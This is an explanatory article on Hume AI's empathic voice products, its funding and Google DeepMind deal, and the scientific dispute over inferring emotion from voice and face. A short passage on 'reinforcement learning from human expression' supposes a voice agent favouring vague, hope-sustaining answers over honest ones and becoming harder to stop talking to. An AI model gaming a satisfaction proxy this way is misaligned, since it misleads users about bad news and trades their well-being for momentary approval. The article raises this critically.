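# Hume AI: empathic voice models and The Hume Initiative's ethics guidelines

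## Hume AI's founding, funding and change of business

Hume AI is a New York company that measures how people express emotion, especially in the voice. The psychologist Alan Cowen founded it in March 2021. Its best-known products were voice systems that adjusted their words and tone to the user's tone of voice. In January 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind licensed some of Hume's technology and hired Cowen. Hume shut down the voice systems that November and now mainly sells data, measurement and testing to companies that build voice AI.

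Prosody is the pitch, pace, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of speech, which can turn "fine" from agreement into complaint. Text-to-speech software, such as Hume's Octave, turned written text into spoken audio. A speech-to-speech system, such as Hume's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), took spoken input and gave a spoken reply. A large language model learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, which allows it to write replies. According to Hume AI's product documentation, *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, EVI transcribed the user's speech, attached measures of vocal expression to each sentence, composed an answer with a language model and spoke it aloud.

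The Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that Hume set up to write ethics rules, uses the wider term "empathic AI" for any technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion. A system can meet this definition whether or not it feels anything.

### Cowen and the case for well-being

After a PhD in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, Cowen led the team at Google AI working on affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with detecting and simulating emotion, according to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Cowen's academic work produced semantic space theory, a statistical way of mapping emotions as points in a space of many dimensions. Cowen told VentureBeat when the company launched in 2022 that most emotion researchers had been studying a handful of posed expressions in the lab, while Cowen's research aimed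 to find out how people express emotion in the world. Companies began calling after leading journals published the results.

The founding team also included John Beadle and Janet Ho, both from the investment firm Aegis Ventures. The company is named after the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that emotions drive choice. In *About*, Hume AI concludes from this that people's emotions should guide algorithms if those algorithms are to serve people's preferences.

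In arguing for the company, Cowen told VentureBeat that a search engine or social media feed that learns from clicks is already a kind of emotion AI, whether or not its developers know it, because people's feelings affect what they notice and click on. If a feed is designed to maximise engagement (time and clicks) and outrage keeps people scrolling, its developers will see the extra time but not the outrage behind it. Cowen proposed measuring emotion directly through expression (observable behaviour such as a tone of voice, a laugh or a frown) and using those measurements to optimise for people's well-being.

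By 2024 Cowen was applying the same reasoning to language models. Developers commonly refine these models by having people rate their answers. In a press release (Hume AI, 2024), Cowen called such ratings superficial and "error-prone". He said a better system would learn "directly from proxies of human happiness" and update with every person it talked to.

The difficulty with "proxies" is that a system can raise them without doing the person any good, which is why engagement, measured by clicks, went wrong as a goal. A pleased tone of voice is plausibly closer to well-being than a click, but it is still a reaction in the moment. In its 2024 press release, Hume described itself as building AI "optimized for human well-being" and, a few paragraphs later, described EVI's responses as optimised for "user satisfaction". A person can be satisfied with every conversation and still be worse off for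 having had so many. Os Keyes, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Washington, was sceptical from the start, telling VentureBeat that the founders seemed well-intentioned but that "it's tech causing the problem they're trying to fix".

### Three announced rounds

VentureBeat reported that Hume had ten employees and had recently raised $5 million when it came out of stealth in 2022. The report did not name a lead investor. Hume was working with Hoomano, a startup that wrote software for social robots, and with medical researchers who wanted to know whether its models could detect symptoms of depression and schizophrenia. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, complained that the company seemed to have released nothing publicly "apart from some datasets they made".

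Hume raised $12.7 million in its Series A in January 2023. Union Square Ventures (USV) led the round, as Hume's law firm, Morrison Foerster, confirmed in *MoFo Advises Hume AI on $12.7 Million Series A Investment*. At that point Hume was selling a toolkit to software developers. USV's post *Hume AI* (2023) described models that captured hundreds of signals in the face, body, language and voice, along with tools for adapting them "to drive specific metrics in any application". That phrase is in tension with Cowen's argument, since a customer's metric could be engagement.

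EQT Ventures led the $50 million Series B, which Hume announced on 27 March 2024 together with the first version of EVI. Union Square Ventures invested again, as did Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, the fund Metaplanet, and the investment arms of Comcast, LG and the hospital group Northwell. Contrary Research also lists Northwell among Hume's partners in digital therapy and mental health. The press release gave the team size as 35, while Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* described growth from 15 to 30 employees over the previous year.

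These three rounds add up to $67.7 million. Press reports give higher totals, $74 million in eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) and about $80 million elsewhere. The announced rounds do not account for the extra $6 million to $12 million. Startups often raise smaller sums between rounds without publicising them, which would explain why the press totals are higher and why they differ, but this is a guess.

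### The Google DeepMind deal

WIRED reported on 22 January 2026 that DeepMind had agreed to license Hume's technology and hire Cowen and several of its top engineers. WIRED's unnamed sources said the group would help Google build voice and emotion technology into its most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) puts the number of engineers at roughly seven.

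Hume AI (2026) confirmed Cowen's move and a non-exclusive licence to "certain technologies" in an announcement the same day, but did not name the technologies or a price. Because the licence was non-exclusive, Hume could still use the technology and license it to Google's competitors. The company remained independent and kept its data business and, for the time being, its voice models.

Andrew Ettinger took over as chief executive. He had been chief revenue officer at Appen, which supplies AI laboratories with training data and evaluation software, and his appointment suggested that Hume was moving toward similar work. Ettinger said Hume was on track for more than $100 million in revenue in 2026 from research partnerships with AI laboratories and other companies, not counting what Google was paying. Beadle gave WIRED a similar figure. Both had a stake in the business and were speaking three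 weeks into the year, so the figure is best read as a target.

Deals like this draw antitrust attention because they can achieve much of what an acquisition does without legally being one. Merger review normally applies when one company buys another's shares or assets. A non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with its owner, and engineers are free to change jobs, so there may be no purchase for a regulator to examine. eWeek made this point about the Hume deal and compared it with earlier ones. Microsoft paid $650 million in a deal that brought it the founders of the AI startup Inflection and dozens of their staff. Amazon hired several co-founders of another startup, Adept, and Google licensed technology from the coding company Windsurf for $2.4 billion and hired its chief executive. DeepMind has since made another such deal, agreeing to pay roughly $100 million to license Contextual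 AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

One concern is that the startup left behind still exists legally but no longer competes. The Decoder called the Hume licence "a covert takeover with extra steps" in *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*. A reasonable reply is that hiring people gives a company much less control than owning a business does. Google paid more than $2 billion in a similar deal for Noam Shazeer and part of the team at the chatbot company Character.ai, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Rivals could also still hire from Google and buy from Hume.

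Within ten months, Hume had withdrawn the voice products that competed with Google's, which gives some support to the worry. The deal was probably not the only cause, though. Hume was already offering its research tools to other laboratories before Cowen left, and Contrary Research had warned in its January 2026 profile that OpenAI, Google and others were building emotionally expressive voice into their own models. With $50 million from its last round, Hume would have struggled to keep pace with them under any chief executive, and losing its chief scientist and seven senior engineers must have made this harder.

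### From voice products to data and evaluation

The day before the deal became public, Hume explained its new business in a blog post by Baum, *Building Voice Models Is No Longer a Modeling Problem*. Baum wrote that research teams at the big laboratories spend roughly 80% of their effort assembling the right data and the systems to train and test with it. Hume had built such systems for its own models and could now sell them. In the post, Hume offers speech recordings tagged for more than 200 emotions and 400 voice characteristics, and human ratings of hundreds of thousands of audio samples in as little as four hours. The post also describes a "voice gym", a set of structured prompts from settings such as customer service and medicine. Laboratories use it to collect people's preferences between spoken responses, then train their models to repeat the behaviour that listeners preferred.

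The prices of the old products help explain the move. EVI and Octave shared monthly plans ranging from free to $500, and larger customers negotiated their own terms, according to Hume AI's *Pricing*. Hume reported more than 100,000 developers and businesses using its technology in November 2025. Contrary Research notes that services with a free tier typically turn between 1% and 10% of their users into paying customers. If 10% of Hume's users had paid $500 a month, subscriptions would have brought in $60 million a year, and most would have paid far less. A few contracts with large AI laboratories could plausibly be worth more than all the subscriptions combined.

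For some months Hume tried to do both. The January announcement promised new text-to-speech and speech-to-speech models "in the coming weeks". In March the company released TADA, its first open-source text-to-speech model, TestingCatalog reported. But in late October the newest speech-to-speech model in the EVI documentation was still EVI 4-mini, from a year earlier. By then the same page carried a notice that access to EVI and Hume's text-to-speech service would end on 13 November 2026, after which Hume would permanently delete the data in customers' accounts. The notice directed customers looking for a replacement to VoiceEQ, Hume's public ranking of other companies' voice models. Companies that had built on EVI included Vonova, which used it for customer support agents, and hpy, which makes software for therapists.

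Expression measurement, the oldest line of business, has survived in an altered form. The earlier product scored faces, voices and written text. On its home page in mid-November 2026 Hume AI was advertising "Expression APIs" (an API is an interface through which one company's software calls another's) for vocal expression, timing and the dynamics of conversation, with no mention of faces. Around this the company has put several newer products:

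- recorded speech for training models, either ready-made or to order, which Hume AI's *Speech Data* offers in more than 50 languages and with specialities such as call-centre audio and interruptions
- ratings by human listeners, who score recordings or try out live conversations, through Hume AI's *Human Feedback API*
- the Audio Decisions API, a model that estimates how human raters would answer a question about a recording

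Hume now describes itself as "building the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". It says its users include five of the seven leading AI laboratories, but does not name them.

The change of business gives Hume less control over how Cowen's founding idea is used. While Hume ran EVI, it could decide what the system was optimised for. Now it supplies ratings and recordings, and a laboratory that buys judgments of how warm or natural a voice sounds can use them equally well to make an assistant more helpful or to make it harder to stop talking to. Hume also now grades companies it hopes to sell to. In November 2026 a Google model ranked first on VoiceEQ, 0.02 points ahead of an OpenAI model, while Google held a licence to Hume's technology and employed its founder. This is not evidence of bias in the scores, but a buyer relying on the ranking would want to know about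 it.

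## Measuring emotional expression and the dispute over what it shows

A customer who has spent twenty minutes on hold may be furious but speak slowly and evenly to avoid antagonising the agent who can approve a refund. The anger is the experienced emotion, which is what a person feels and which researchers usually learn by asking. The slow, even speech is the expression. If most listeners would call the voice calm, calm is the perceived emotion, which is what other people take an expression to mean.

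Software that scores this voice as calm correctly predicts how listeners hear it but misjudges how the customer feels. Ratings from more listeners would not correct the mistake, because the listeners make it too. Asking the customer might, although people also misremember their feelings or prefer not to admit them. The dispute over Hume's science is mostly about how much a person or a machine can infer about what someone feels from how they express it.

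### Semantic space theory

For half a century, much of the research on expression followed the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) have facial expressions that people everywhere share. In one experiment, members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea posed faces for short scenarios, such as the death of a child, and American participants then recognised the emotions with high accuracy, as Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026). Researchers in a rival tradition describe feelings on two broad scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is).

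Cowen's semantic space theory assumes neither scheme at the start. Researchers show people a wide range of material and let them describe their reactions with dozens of emotion words. They then analyze the answers to see how many separate kinds of emotion appear, whether those kinds have sharp boundaries, and whether emotion names or the two broad scales describe the answers better.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, applied the method to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotion words and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 100. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants and the Japanese one had 61.

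The number of dimensions could be well below 34, since people may use several words for the same reaction. To count the dimensions, the researchers put the average ratings into two tables, X for English and Y for Japanese, with a row for each video and a column for each emotion. They then looked for the set of weights on the emotion words, α, that maximises Cov(Xα, Yα), which measures how much the weighted scores in the two tables rise and fall together, with the length of α fixed at 1. Each later set of weights does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. This variant of principal component analysis finds patterns that both groups share, whereas the ordinary version finds the strongest patterns in a single table, which may be peculiar to one group. The researchers counted a pattern only if it also appeared in the ratings of participants left out of the calculation.

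At least 21 patterns passed, including amusement, awkwardness, boredom, relief and triumph. Cowen had found 27 in earlier work within a single culture, so the count depends partly on who takes part and what they watch.

The study found that the boundaries between emotions are gradual. Many videos evoked mixtures, such as amusement with joy or anger with fear. A "dimension" here is a direction in which reactions can vary, and a single reaction can lie along several at once.

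The English and Japanese ratings also agreed more closely on emotion names than on the broad scales. After allowing for disagreement within each group, the two groups' ratings of amusement, fear and sadness correlated at above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.74 for valence and −0.065 for arousal, effectively no relationship. Cowen and colleagues conclude that specific feelings come first and that valence and arousal are later judgements, more dependent on culture. But the arousal correlation is so low that the two groups may simply have understood the scale differently.

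Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* criticises the older schemes more strongly, quoting a 2019 paper by Cowen and others. According to that paper, Ekman's six emotions and the valence-arousal model each capture at most 30% of the variance in the experiences people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise.

Hume's scientists and their collaborators have used the same approach on the voice. Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI* reports that American listeners distinguished at least 24 meanings in vocal bursts, brief nonverbal sounds such as laughs, sighs and gasps. With the words held constant, English-speaking listeners in the United States and India distinguished at least 12 shared meanings in prosody. *The expression of awe* explains that the speakers in the prosody study came from five countries and had been told to convey particular emotions by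 tone of voice. Both results therefore concern perceived emotion. They are good evidence that people can convey a dozen or more feelings by voice when they try to, and that strangers in another country will often understand. They don't show how often people who feel awe or anger actually sound that way.

### Comparing expressions with feelings

Cowen and the psychologist Dacher Keltner, with colleagues at Google, studied faces outside the laboratory in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, which *Nature* published online in December 2020. They trained a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, to recognise 16 facial expressions and ran it on 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They then checked which expressions occurred in which contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. About 70% of the pattern linking expressions to contexts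 held across 12 world regions.

The people in those videos did not report what they felt, and the network was trained on ratings from English speakers in India. People also choose which moments to film and post. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading critic of Ekman's account, wrote *Nature*'s commentary on the study. She has long argued that an emotion label on a face is the observer's inference. On that view, the study found that faces people would call joyful appear in similar settings around the world, but it did not establish what the people making those faces felt.

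The 2024 experiment went further by collecting both facial recordings and self-reports. Participants recorded themselves on webcams while watching the videos, producing 45,231 reactions. Two American raters judged each two-second segment, and a neural network also scored the face. Cowen and colleagues then tested whether these judgements could predict the feelings viewers reported.

When averaged over many viewers, facial reactions to a video predicted the average reported experience, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Facial reactions distinguished at least 12 of the 21 dimensions of experience. Some feelings that matter a good deal in practice were grouped together: fear with anxiety, joy with relief, and sadness with anger.

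One person's face was far less informative. The correlation between a single recording and the average experience of a video was only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. An American recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression, and a Japanese one 3.1%. Capturing 80% of that variation would take about 24 American or 125 Japanese viewers per video, according to the researchers' formula. The experiment had roughly 15 English-language and 6 Japanese reactions per video, so the group correlations are estimates of what much larger samples would give.

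Part of this variation reflects real differences in feeling, since people laugh at different things. When the researchers compared viewers' faces with the viewers' own reports, 70% of what the faces explained in those reports was specific to the individual. A person's face may therefore reveal more about that person's feelings than the 0.26 figure suggests. The researchers could not say how much more, because they did not know how consistently people report their own emotions.

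The viewers' instructions, which a customer on hold would not receive, probably made their faces more expressive. After some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions, the researchers told viewers to "use your face expressively" and react so that others would understand.

Culture also affected the results. A model trained on American reactions was useless on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. The correlation rose to 0.67 once the researchers adjusted for the average strength and spread of expressions in each country. People in the two countries moved their faces in similar ways, but North Americans and Europeans showed amusement, disgust and joy over 60% more strongly than Japanese people did. This supports Cowen's view that expressions have similar meanings across these cultures, but it also means that software can fail completely in a new population until someone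 recalibrates it.

### From experiments to APIs

By its launch in 2022, Hume's training data included more than 1.1 million images and videos of faces from over 30,000 people in six countries, Cowen told VentureBeat. It also included more than 900,000 audio recordings of over 25,000 people voicing emotions, with labels based on self-reported experience.

Later that year Hume researchers helped run ExVo, a competition on vocal bursts, such as laughs and gasps, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They supplied 59,201 recordings by 1,702 speakers from China, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Entrants could estimate the strength of ten emotions along with the speaker's age and country, generate new vocal bursts, or adapt a model to an unfamiliar speaker from a couple of examples. The organisers' baseline systems scored 0.335 on the combined estimation task and 0.174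 on generation, using composite measures devised for the contest. On adapting to new speakers, the baseline scored 0.444, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human ratings.

Hume sold developers access to this kind of model through its Expression Measurement API, which it withdrew in June 2026. A customer uploaded a recording and received scores for dozens of emotion words. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, a score reflects how likely an average person would be to use that word for the expression, so a high score for frustration predicted how observers would describe it.

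Hume launched a replacement on 6 October 2026, which still scores faces as well as voices. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* lists 413 vocal expressions, 190 voice attributes such as "monotone", 48 facial expressions and 27 visible features such as a smile.

Hume trained its speech models on more than 260,000 recordings, and the emotional portion is mostly performed speech, according to Hume's posts as collected in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026). For the face model, participants photographed themselves mimicking a reference expression, then rated their own and other people's pictures. This is sensible training for a model of perceived emotion, but it prepares a model less well for people who hide their feelings, such as a furious customer who speaks in an even voice.

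Hume compared its speech model with ten others on more than 9,000 recordings from 32 public datasets. The test measured how reliably a model gives, for instance, a higher sadness score to a recording labelled sad than to one without sadness. Hume's model came first, but on Hume's internal test of finer-grained emotions in 16 languages, it only matched Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model.

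The Audio Decision API followed on 2 November. A developer sends a recording, a question and a list of possible answers. One of Hume's examples is "Does the customer sound frustrated?" The model returns a probability for each answer, predicting how human raters would divide. For a recording in which all eight listeners agreed that the speaker had stressed the word "stifle", the model gave "yes" a probability of about 96%.

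In an initial evaluation, according to Releasebot, the model reached 70.7% agreement with a human panel's average judgement, compared with 56.5% for individual raters. Its confidence was well calibrated on Hume's internal test, where the crowd agreed 74% of the time when the model was 75% confident. On two of four public benchmarks, the average gap between confidence and agreement was about 11 percentage points. The four benchmarks cover sound quality, the naturalness of synthetic speech, and the quality and appeal of recordings, so a contact centre would learn little from them about how well the model detects frustration.

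### The objection

In 2019 Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on inferring emotions from facial movements. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To infer an emotion from an expression, one needs the expression to appear reliably when people feel that emotion.
2. The expression also has to be specific, appearing seldom when people feel something else.
3. Both conditions have to hold across situations, individuals and cultures.
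4. The usual candidates, such as the scowl for anger, do not meet these conditions.

They concluded, in words that VentureBeat quotes, that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", or anger from a scowl.

On reliability, researchers have found that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. Specificity matters just as much. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are angry and 30 of them scowl. If 10% of the other 900 also scowl, perhaps from concentration or a headache, that adds 90 people who scowl but aren't angry. Someone who took every scowl for anger would be wrong three times out of four.

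Professional actors do not follow the stereotypes consistently either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial poses. Observers' judgements also changed when they read the scenario along with the photograph.

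The argument is strongest against systems that treat one facial pose as the sign of one emotion. Hume's models score many features at once and allow for blends, which should recover some information that a system looking only for scowls would lose. Cowen accepts much of the criticism. He and his colleagues write that their findings do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of underlying emotional states. They disagree with Barrett about how much a large group's expressions reveal and about culture, holding that expressions differ between countries mainly in intensity.

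The 2019 review concerned faces, but the same conditions apply to voices. A French speaker answering a survey in English may hesitate over a word, and software could mistake this for emotion. Disabilities, autism and dialects such as African-American Vernacular English also affect how people sound.

Racial bias is another problem. VentureBeat cites research in which popular emotion-analysis products assigned more negative emotions to Black men's faces than to white men's. One cause is unbalanced data, since at least one common public dataset has far more white faces than Asian or Black ones. Hume's wider recruitment may help with this. But if raters themselves tend to see anger in Black faces, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will repeat their prejudice while scoring as highly accurate. Cowen and colleagues checked their 2024 annotations for racial bias and reported finding none,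 but each new product, population and set of raters needs its own check.

Recent work partly supports both sides. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people across cultures produce largely similar facial expressions of emotion, with differences that depend on whether the expressions are posed or spontaneous. Medal winners and losers at the 2004 Olympics, for example, made similar faces whatever their country. In another of the studies, Japanese students hid their distress with smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans did not. The similarities weaken the claim that culture determines what expressions mean. They are much less useful for judging what one person feels, since people everywhere might smile both from pleasure and out of politeness.

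Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, found similarly mixed results for 22 positive emotions. They filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing events from their own lives and coded the most expressive moments. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight emotions, nine had other signs, such as a raised chin for determination, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial actions. The researchers warn against using studies of what observers recognise to infer what people produce when they feel something, which is the inference at issue in much of emotion AI. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 experiment with Cowen.

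### "Is the caller frustrated?"

Hume AI replies that it does not claim to read feelings. It tells customers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression, and says its labels "should not be interpreted as direct inferences" of how someone feels. It also advises them to test applications in each population and to work out which signals matter in their own setting, since anger sounds different on a football field than on a customer service call.

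If accepted as stated, this reply answers most of Barrett's argument. A model can predict what listeners would say as long as listeners agree reasonably well. A business also doesn't always need to know what customers feel. If certain vocal patterns predict that callers will cancel, the company can act on the prediction and check it against actual cancellations.

Hume's marketing does not always keep to this. Its announcement of the Audio Decision API gave "Does the customer sound frustrated?" as a sample question, which asks about perceived emotion. It also listed "identifying if the caller is frustrated" as a use, which is a claim about what the caller feels. Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* also contains both ideas. It defines emotional meaning by what listeners perceive, then says that trained listeners can predict a remarkable amount about a speaker's state from prosody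 alone.

A manager who searches an archive for frustrated callers usually wants the people who were frustrated, rather than everyone who sounded that way. The search will miss a furious caller who stayed polite and may include someone who merely speaks bluntly. Changing the dashboard label to "sounds frustrated" would make it accurate, but the manager would still review the same calls.

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the score is used. If software wrongly detects frustration and offers a human agent, the caller loses very little. Hume also promotes expression measurement for job interviews, where Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* suggests "highlighting moments for closer review". A nervous or non-native speaker could lose a job because a reviewer mistook a prediction of how listeners would judge the candidate for a fact about the candidate. Agreement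 with a panel of listeners is not enough evidence for that use. An employer would need to show that the scores predict job performance, and do so equally well for candidates with different accents, disabilities and backgrounds.

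## How Hume's voice models work and how well they respond to tone

EVI used expression scores during live conversations. No one reviewed the scores first, so a wrong score directly affected the next reply.

### One turn of a conversation

Suppose a caller tells an airline's automated agent, which runs on EVI, "I've been on hold for twenty minutes." The airline's software streams the sound to Hume while the caller is still talking. Speech recognition turns it into text, and a prosody model scores the voice's tune, rhythm and timbre (its texture, such as breathy or harsh). Hume AI's website uses the same sentence to illustrate its current measurement product, with scores of 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest.

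EVI then had to decide whether the caller had finished. The simplest method is to wait for silence, but people also pause to think or look for a booking number. EVI also used tone of voice, because pitch and rhythm often change as a speaker finishes. In April 2026, according to Releasebot, Hume let developers set the wait after speech stopped to between half a second and three seconds, with a default of 0.8 seconds. The agent interrupts people if the wait is too short and seems slow if it is too long.

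The developer chose which language model composed the reply. Hume offered its own models, which processed words and sound together, and also supported outside ones such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, according to Hume AI's *Language model*. For models that only process text, Hume AI suggests in its documentation on expression measurement that developers convert the expression scores into words and add them to the model's input, for example to indicate that a caller sounded frustrated. The model still receives no audio, so it has little chance of detecting a wrong score.

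Finally, EVI spoke the reply. Hume AI describes the voice as matching the user's "vibe", though it was meant to complement unpleasant emotions rather than copy them. A frustrated user would hear an apologetic voice, and a sad user would hear a sympathetic one. By default, EVI stopped and listened once the user had spoken over it for 0.8 seconds, so a cough would not usually interrupt it.

### From EVI 2 to EVI 4-mini

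The first EVI, announced in March 2024, already had all these stages. EVI 2 followed about six months later. It had 40% lower latency (the delay before a reply) and cost developers 30% less, according to VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o voice mode*.

Hume introduced EVI 3 on 29 May 2025 and opened it to developers on 17 July, according to Plushcap's *Hume Blog*, an index of the company's posts. Hume trained the model first on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and then on millions of hours of speech, so it could learn how language and voice go together. It could speak in any voice without extra training for each one, according to Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API*.

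Contrary Research reports that EVI 3 produced a response in under 300 milliseconds, but that in practice the reply came 1.2 seconds after the user stopped speaking. Most of the difference was probably the wait to see whether the user had finished. The later default wait of 0.8 seconds plus 0.3 seconds to produce a response gives 1.1 seconds, close to the reported gap. Judging more accurately when people have finished talking would therefore have improved the conversation more than a faster model.

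Hume released EVI 4-mini on 1 October 2025. It worked in 11 languages, where EVI 3 supported only English, and responded about 100 milliseconds faster, according to Hume AI's *EVI Version*. But it could not generate its own replies, so developers had to connect an outside language model, whose text Hume's Octave 2 then spoke. Hume had presented EVI 3 as a single model for language and voice, but EVI 4-mini went back to combining separate models. This made new languages easier to add, since the outside models already wrote them well, but it also meant that the wording of replies again came from a text model.

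### Learning from people's reactions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses, receives a score for each, and adjusts so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For chatbots, the scores usually come from people who rate or compare answers. Hume's version, which it calls reinforcement learning from human expression, bases the scores on how people react. If a reply makes a user sound pleased, the model should become more likely to give similar replies.

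In its launch post, Hume AI wrote that EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction", but the company has described this goal more fully than the method. The same post mentions an earlier product, Custom Models, which used expression measurements to predict people's preferences. A similar predictor could score EVI's replies. The system would then look for the reply *a* in context *c* that maximises E[*r*(*e*) | *c*, *a*], where *e* is the user's expression after the reply and *r* converts it into a score.

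The method depends almost entirely on *r*, which neither the launch post nor the EVI documentation defines. They also leave out how long after a reply Hume measured the reaction, and whether the model changed during ordinary use or only when Hume retrained it. The launch post reports no experiment comparing this method with training on ratings.

These details matter because people react to their situation as well as to the agent. A caller who learns that a ticket is non-refundable will sound unhappy however kindly the agent explains it. A crude score would rate the honest answer below a vague one that kept the caller hopeful. Comparing several replies to the same bad news would reduce this problem, but the vague reply might still score higher because the caller would be disappointed only after the call.

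### Octave and TADA

Hume released Octave, its text-to-speech model, in February 2025. The company built it on a language model so that its delivery could reflect the meaning of a passage, which older systems take little account of. For example, Octave may be able to use the surrounding text to read "You shouldn't have" warmly after a gift and coldly after a betrayal.

Developers could also direct the performance with written acting instructions, speed settings and control over silences, and could keep the delivery coherent from one passage to the next, according to Hume AI's *Hume API*. Hume AI's *Reference* (2025) adds that they could provide context to influence the style, and that Octave generated a voice if they did not specify one.

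According to Plushcap, Hume posted in May 2026 that voice models easily sounded angry or sad but struggled with unusual combinations, such as bored and fast or joyful and shy. Bored people usually speak slowly, so a model trained on ordinary recordings gets few examples of bored, fast speech. Hume responded by collecting recordings that deliberately mix emotions with speaking styles.

TestingCatalog reported that Octave 2, released with EVI 4-mini, supported 11 languages and responded in under 200 milliseconds. In November 2025 Hume added voice conversion, which keeps the timing and expression of a recorded performance but changes the voice.

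TADA (Text Audio Dual Alignment) came out in March 2026. Speech models commonly use many more units for a second of sound than for the matching text, so they take many steps per word and sometimes skip or repeat words. TADA pairs text and sound one to one, which makes generation five times faster, according to Product Hunt. It can handle 700 seconds of audio. People can download TADA and run it themselves, so it remains usable after the shutdown that ended EVI and Octave.

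### Does tone change the answer?

In 2024 a journalist at *The Observer* said "I love you" to EVI in a venomous tone, and EVI scored the sentence 1 out of 1 for love. EVI seems to have given the words more weight than the tone. This is only one example, and such a sentence is probably rare in any training data. But a voice agent should have its greatest advantage over a system that reads only a transcript when the speaker's tone contradicts the words.

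Hume's own tests of EVI 3 were more favourable. In blind comparisons, people rated it higher on average than OpenAI's GPT-4o for empathy and other qualities, according to CallSphere's *Hume EVI 3*. Hume also reported that EVI 3 understood emotion better than GPT-4o and was faster than GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Live, although the startup Sesame's chatbot was faster still, according to Jikguard's *Hume's new EVI 3 model lets you customize AI voices*. Blind ratings prevent people from favouring a brand, but they are weaker evidence that a system uses the speaker's tone, since a kind reply in a pleasant voice can seem empathetic even if the system worked only from the words.

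In July 2026 Hume published a more direct test, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark evaluated more than 40 models on producing speech, holding conversations, judging recordings and transcribing. People gave 785,679 ratings of text-to-speech and 48,053 of speech-to-speech without knowing which system they were hearing.

To test responses to tone, the researchers gave each conversational system the same words as audio and as a transcript. For example, a bank's agent might ask whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment, and the customer might hesitantly answer "yes". A system that uses the hesitation should respond better to the audio than to the transcript, perhaps by asking again before approving the payment. Subtracting the transcript rating from the audio rating therefore estimates how much hearing the customer helped.

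For most systems it did not help reliably. The researchers tested 15 systems on nine naturalistic scenarios and ten scripted ones:

| Scenarios | Better with audio | Unchanged | Worse with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Scripted | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Nine systems changed direction between the two sets. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 consistently gained 0.17 points on a five-point scale, while three Gemini systems stayed close to zero on both sets.

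Gemini 3.1 Flash Live nevertheless had the highest rating for emotion alignment, which covers cases like the hesitant "yes". It scored 3.76, just ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 at 3.74. This may be because an agent that double-checks every risky confirmation will do well whether or not it detects the hesitation. That might be good enough for a bank, but detecting the hesitation matters for a product sold on its emotional intelligence.

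Some models can perceive tone when asked about it directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview picked which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly 88.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Naming the main emotion in a single clip from 48 options was much harder, partly because many of the labels overlap, and the best model was right only 22.7% of the time. A system that gains little from audio may therefore still detect tone but fail to act on it.

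Emotion can also make the transcript less accurate, so a system that depends on it starts with more mistakes when the speaker is laughing. ElevenLabs' Scribe, the most accurate transcription system overall, had an error rate of 7.81% on excited or amused speech, compared with 4.15% on intense negative speech such as anger.

Comparing audio with transcripts is a good idea, but the evidence from it is limited. Each spoken reply received an average of 42 ratings, enough to estimate fairly precisely how people judged that reply. More ratings cannot show how a system would behave outside the 19 situations tested. The researchers present these results as descriptive and list paired statistical tests as future work, so a gain of 0.17 might shrink or disappear in new situations.

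The benchmark tested TADA but not EVI or Octave, and the discussion of results does not mention TADA. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well EVI, Hume's own voice agent, responded to tone, even though Hume was still selling EVI when it published the study.

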